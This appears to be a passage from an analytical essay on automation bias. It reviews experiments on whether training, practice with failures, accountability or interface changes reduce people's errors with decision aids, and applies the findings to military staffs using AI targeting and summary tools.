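Students gained about 11 correct responses with the aid and lost about six, so they did better with it overall. The figure of six comes from subtracting the other results from the total. A course that persuaded students to ignore the aid would have prevented the six errors but also lost the 11 gains.

These students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed almost two thirds of the wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges would have shown each one to be wrong. A general warning makes people aware that a tool makes mistakes, but it doesn't lead them to suspect a mistake in the instruction on the screen.

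### Explaining the bias

Skitka then tested three kinds of training on 144 students.

Forty-eight students worked alone, and the other 96 worked in 48 pairs. All of them were told that the aid could fail. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and another that they had to. The last group also had to check, but its instructors first explained omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Everyone then practiced for five minutes, and nobody had to pass a test before the experiment began.

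| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| Explanation of automation bias, plus "you must check" | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation reduced commission errors by a third compared with the ordinary instructions. But students who had just heard about automation bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same pattern.

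The evidence is somewhat weaker than Skitka's report suggests. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. The printed averages and standard deviations produce an F of about 3.8 if the groups were equal in size. The larger number may be an intermediate figure from the same calculation. An F of 3.8 would still arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the training made no difference. But the recalculation also implies that two groups had to differ by about 1.1 errors to pass Skitka's follow-up test. The group given the explanation made 1.25 fewer errors than the group given ordinary instructions, but only 0.72 fewer than the group told "you must check". The explanation probably helped, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that it helped more than an order to check.

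Skitka also doesn't report how the three groups responded when the aid was right. If the crews faced the same mix of events as the students in the earlier experiment, training prevented 1.25 commission errors for every 88 correct announcements. Trained students would then have made more errors in total if they mishandled two more of those 88 than untrained students did.

Working in pairs did not help either. On average, students followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people had checked independently and either could stop a mistake, a pair would have followed about 29%, so the pairs' checks were evidently not independent. The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties. A second approver on a busy staff may be in a similar position.

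### Practising with failures

An instructor can also let students discover for themselves that the aid fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. To check the aid, students had to click on tank levels, gas flows and other readings. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers could measure checking separately from errors.

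All the students learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, and all were warned that it could fail. They then practised on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two faults for the other, and an experimenter told the students in that second group what had happened.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last. During quiet periods, students who had experienced missed alarms looked up 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of those who had only heard a warning. These percentages are consistent with two of 11 people and eight of 10, so the difference is large but the sample is tiny.

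By the second missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%. The warned students had by then experienced one missed alarm, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from the practice session. Military staffs can also learn from a real miss, but the first launcher that Maven fails to mark may fire at them.

The practice did not reduce commission errors. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) instead planted wrong diagnoses in training. Those students verified later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing.

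People seem to learn to distrust a particular function rather than the whole machine. This is sensible, since one part of a tool can be much better than another. In a Maven course, then, practice with mislabelled trucks will probably not teach analysts to search for launchers that the tool has not marked with a yellow box. They would need exercises on both kinds of error, and separate exercises on the language model's summaries.

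### Checking without noticing

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had verified 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, while those who accepted it had verified 49%. But opening a reading did not guarantee that a student took in what it showed. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

Researchers examined this more closely in two later experiments with the same simulator, published together in 2012. In the first, 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had looked at all the necessary readings. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for people who had not been given a suggested answer.

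In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Six of them had not finished checking. The other five had opened all the relevant readings, but four could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was well below normal. On the Vincennes, an operator similarly reported that the aircraft was descending while his own display showed it climbing.

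Only one of the 88 students noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A course could teach people to give more weight to evidence they have noticed, but if they open the right page and don't take in what it shows, requiring them to open it will not be enough. A staff could instead require an analyst to write down the date on the map before approving a target, which is harder to do without reading it. None of these experiments tested that remedy.

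The second experiment also gives the best evidence that experience of failure can reduce commission errors. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones.

| Experiment | Preparation compared | Checking | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
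| Skitka, 144 students | Explanation of automation bias, or ordinary instructions | Not measured | 43% against 64% | No difference |
| Bahner and colleagues, 23 students | Two missed alarms in practice, or a warning only | 19.1 against 14.4 readings a minute in quiet periods | About equal, 74% overall | 18% against 80% at first, then 18% against 22% |
| Later experiment, 88 students | One early wrong diagnosis, or none | 97% against 92% of necessary readings, among the 44 with longer sessions | 5% against 20% | Not tested |

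Error rates cannot be compared across rows because the tasks differed. Within each row, people improved only on the kind of error their preparation had covered, if they improved at all. Skitka's students did not improve on omission errors, even though their instructors had explained this kind of error.

Omission errors are probably harder to train people out of because nothing on the screen prompts a check. An analyst who suspects that the tool missed something has to search the whole picture, not just compare one suspicious label with it. Students in the life-support simulator could do a full search by rechecking a short list of readings, but a staff looking for launchers across a province has no such list.

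### Holding people accountable

Skitka asked the students in her aid experiment whether the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly also followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). This suggests another approach, which is to make it clear that people remain responsible.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of accountability on pilots in a flight simulator. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel accountable, so this difference may only mean that careful pilots both check their instruments and feel responsible for the flight. Pilots in the study also tended to remember seeing cues that had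 not been there.

*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites more favourable evidence from a flight simulation, in which holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. What someone is accountable for may matter. Officers who are accountable for wrong targets have a reason to check recommendations, but making them accountable for the number of targets processed gives them a reason to accept recommendations quickly.

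The Marine Corps already makes every GenAI.mil user responsible for verifying output, but only formally, much as the experimenters did with the pilots. Analysts might feel more responsible if their commander regularly asked how they had checked a claim, though they might also learn to prepare a good answer.

### The trouble with reliable aids

As an aid improves, people have less reason to check it and fewer chances to practise catching its mistakes. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which highly and consistently reliable systems made people complacent, which agrees with Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids. Armed forces can still be better off with a more accurate tool. A tool that is wrong once in 100 uses and misleads its users that one time does less damage than one that is wrong 20 times and misleads them on 10 of those.

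Good tools rarely fail during a lesson, which makes it difficult for instructors to show students real errors. If a tool is right 99% of the time and a student practises on 40 genuine outputs, the student has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 96%. Unless the instructor planted some errors, most students would finish the course with more confidence in the tool and no experience of its mistakes.

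*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

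These figures give some support to Hawley's case for experienced crews, although even the most experienced readers were usually wrong when the advice was wrong. Evidence from other settings is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites a 2011 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias*, for the findings that confidence in one's own decisions can reduce reliance on technology, but familiarity with a technology can make clinicians doubt it less. Experience of the work may therefore reduce reliance, while experience of the tool may increase it. A Maven user with five years of intelligence work and a month on the software could be safer than a colleague with a month of intelligence work and five years on the software.

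Goddard and colleagues also write that decision aids improve overall performance in most research, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce. According to the summary of another review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

The experiments support that sentence if "prevented" means eliminated, since trained people still made errors in every one of them. But training can reduce errors. Skitka's students made a third fewer commission errors after a short explanation, and if a service could achieve the same reduction among Maven users, it would have good reason to train them.

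### Doctors who had already had AI training

The newest evidence comes from *Trust or Verify?* (2025), in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out to measure automation bias among physicians who used the language model ChatGPT-4o to make diagnoses. The trial ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. DecenTrialz's copy of the registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants.

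AI training was a condition of taking part. The registration by Akhtar (2025) describes a programme on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output. DecenTrialz adds that it had to include hands-on practice, and AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that it lasted 20 hours. That is more than three times as long as the Army's operator course. The programme also covered judging the model's answers, which the published descriptions of the Army course do not mention.

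The doctors then worked through six cases. Half of the doctors could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Neither group had to use the suggestions. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers.

Wrong advice affected trained doctors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes what appears to be this trial and reports that physicians showed significant automation bias even when the AI was wrong. AI-Rx concludes that the solution is better system design rather than better education.

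The trial's design cannot support that conclusion. As the title of the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, indicates, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Suppose the trained doctors accepted 40% of the wrong suggestions. The trial would find the same clear automation bias whether untrained doctors would have accepted 60%, in which case training removed a third of it, or also 40%, in which case training had no effect.

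Comparing wrong advice with correct advice, instead of with no advice, can also overstate the harm that wrong advice does. In an invented example, doctors diagnose 70% of certain cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. A trial that compares the two kinds of advice finds a gap of 25 percentage points, but the wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points. The other 15 points are the improvement from correct advice.

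Including people who receive no advice would separate the harm done by wrong advice from the errors people make anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level people reached without AI. This supports the view that wrong advice itself does harm, but it is not evidence about training.

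A companion trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), has the same gap because all the doctors were to complete at least ten hours of training before the comparison of those with and without ChatGPT. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also have AI-literacy training. If so, training may help people use good advice even where it leaves them vulnerable to bad advice. To test this, researchers would need to assign doctors to training at random.

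### Changing the screen or the procedure

Skitka's crew experiment directly compared training with a change to the screen. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. This reminder made no difference, but the explanation of automation bias did. A reminder that appears every time, whether the advice is right or wrong, gives the user no reason to look harder at any particular instruction. The result is evidence against simple reminders, but not against stronger design changes.

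Explanations from the AI have also done little to help people resist its wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are very wide (an odds ratio from about 7 to about 6,900), so the study shows that there was an effect but gives little indication of its size. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias.

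A more promising procedure is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Suppose an officer working alone correctly decides whether an object is a launcher 80% of the time. The tool is right 90% of the time, and the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 100 cases they will disagree 26 times, and those cases will include eight of the tool's ten errors. A staff that carefully examined only the disagreements could catch most of the tool's errors. If it examined 26 cases at random, it would expect to find fewer than three.

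The calculation assumes that the officer and the software make unrelated mistakes, but a farm truck that looks like a launcher may fool both. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Two drafts of a plan will differ in dozens of ways, most of them unimportant, so their differences are less useful for finding the error.

Researchers have often asked people to judge before seeing advice, mainly because this shows who changed their mind. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a simulation in which clinicians prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw advice that could be right or wrong, and then decided whether to change the prescription. The advice improved accuracy in 13.1% of cases, so a first judgement did not stop people from accepting help. But every clinician judged first, as did everyone in the West Point study, so neither study can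 show whether people make fewer errors this way than when they see the advice immediately.

Making a first judgement could also make people stubborn, since they may want to defend an answer they have already given. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they ask the model, and this carries the same risk.

After their group's first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues turned to the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they used a randomized trial to study two additions to a language model's recommendations. According to a Veeva source of the same title, doctors would see the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Unlike the word "Verify", a colour that changes from case to case can direct attention to the doubtful ones. But it can also mislead users if the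 model is confidently wrong, because they may check even less when they see a reassuring colour.

Unlike courses, interface changes reach every user and aren't forgotten after six months. But users still need training. An analyst who sees a low-confidence signal has to know how to investigate the object, and a staff that records first judgements needs people with good judgement. Unskilled users would disagree with the tool so often that their disagreements would no longer single out its errors.

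### How long training lasts

Skitka tested students right after five minutes of practice. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested people with the aid on the same day. In the later life-support experiment, students in the longest sessions worked for four 30-minute blocks after an early wrong diagnosis. At the end they were still checking more than the others, even though their trust in the aid had partly recovered. This is encouraging, but it covers only about two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, while a Maven user may go months without seeing the system make a memorable mistake.

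None of these experiments included a follow-up, so they offer no basis for deciding whether a certificate should last three months or three years. Measuring how quickly the training wears off would take some care, because a test can also train people. The warned students in Bahner's experiment caught the second missed alarm largely because they had just been through the first. If a service tested the same officers after one month and again after six, the second result would partly reflect the first test. The service should instead randomly assign each trained officer to a single test after one, three or six months, and compare each group with untrained officers who take the same test.

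### From gauges to plans

No published randomized study appears to compare military staffs trained to resist automation bias with staffs without that training. The evidence therefore has to come from students and doctors, and it applies to some staff tasks much better than others.

These experiments apply best where the user can compare a recommendation with something reliable. An analyst who checks a yellow box against a picture is doing roughly what Skitka's students did when they compared an instruction with a gauge, although the gauges were always right and pictures are less certain. That analyst's course could reasonably explain automation bias and include practice with wrong labels. This would probably reduce wrong confirmations but not eliminate them.

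Reading an AI summary of forty intelligence reports is closer to the doctors' task, because the text is fluent, the reader is a professional, and the evidence takes time to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The life-support experiments showed a similar tendency on a small scale, as even students who had practised for hours checked complicated faults less completely. A course that teaches officers to check summaries may therefore have little effect if the software makes the source reports slow to open. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source might help more, and the course could then teach officers to use the links.

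Choosing between two courses of action is the task least like those in the experiments. The experimental tasks all had a correct answer, so researchers could count wrong decisions, but a choice between two sound plans may have no correct answer.

Researchers could still measure how much the tool influences that choice. They could give many staffs the same two sound plans, with the tool recommending plan A to half of them and plan B to the other half. If 75% of staffs choose A when the tool recommends it and 40% choose A when the tool recommends B, the recommendation has shifted the share choosing A by 35 percentage points. Researchers could then compare the shift in trained and untrained staffs without having to decide which plan was better.

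A smaller shift might not be an improvement, because officers should give some weight to a good tool's recommendations. To test whether their reliance matches the evidence, the researchers could also vary the support for each recommendation. Some staffs would see one based on current fuel reports and a confirmed bridge, and others would see the same recommendation based on reports from last month. A well-trained staff should respond more to the recommendation with current evidence. If training reduced both responses equally, it would have taught officers to discount the tool but not to judge the evidence behind its recommendations.
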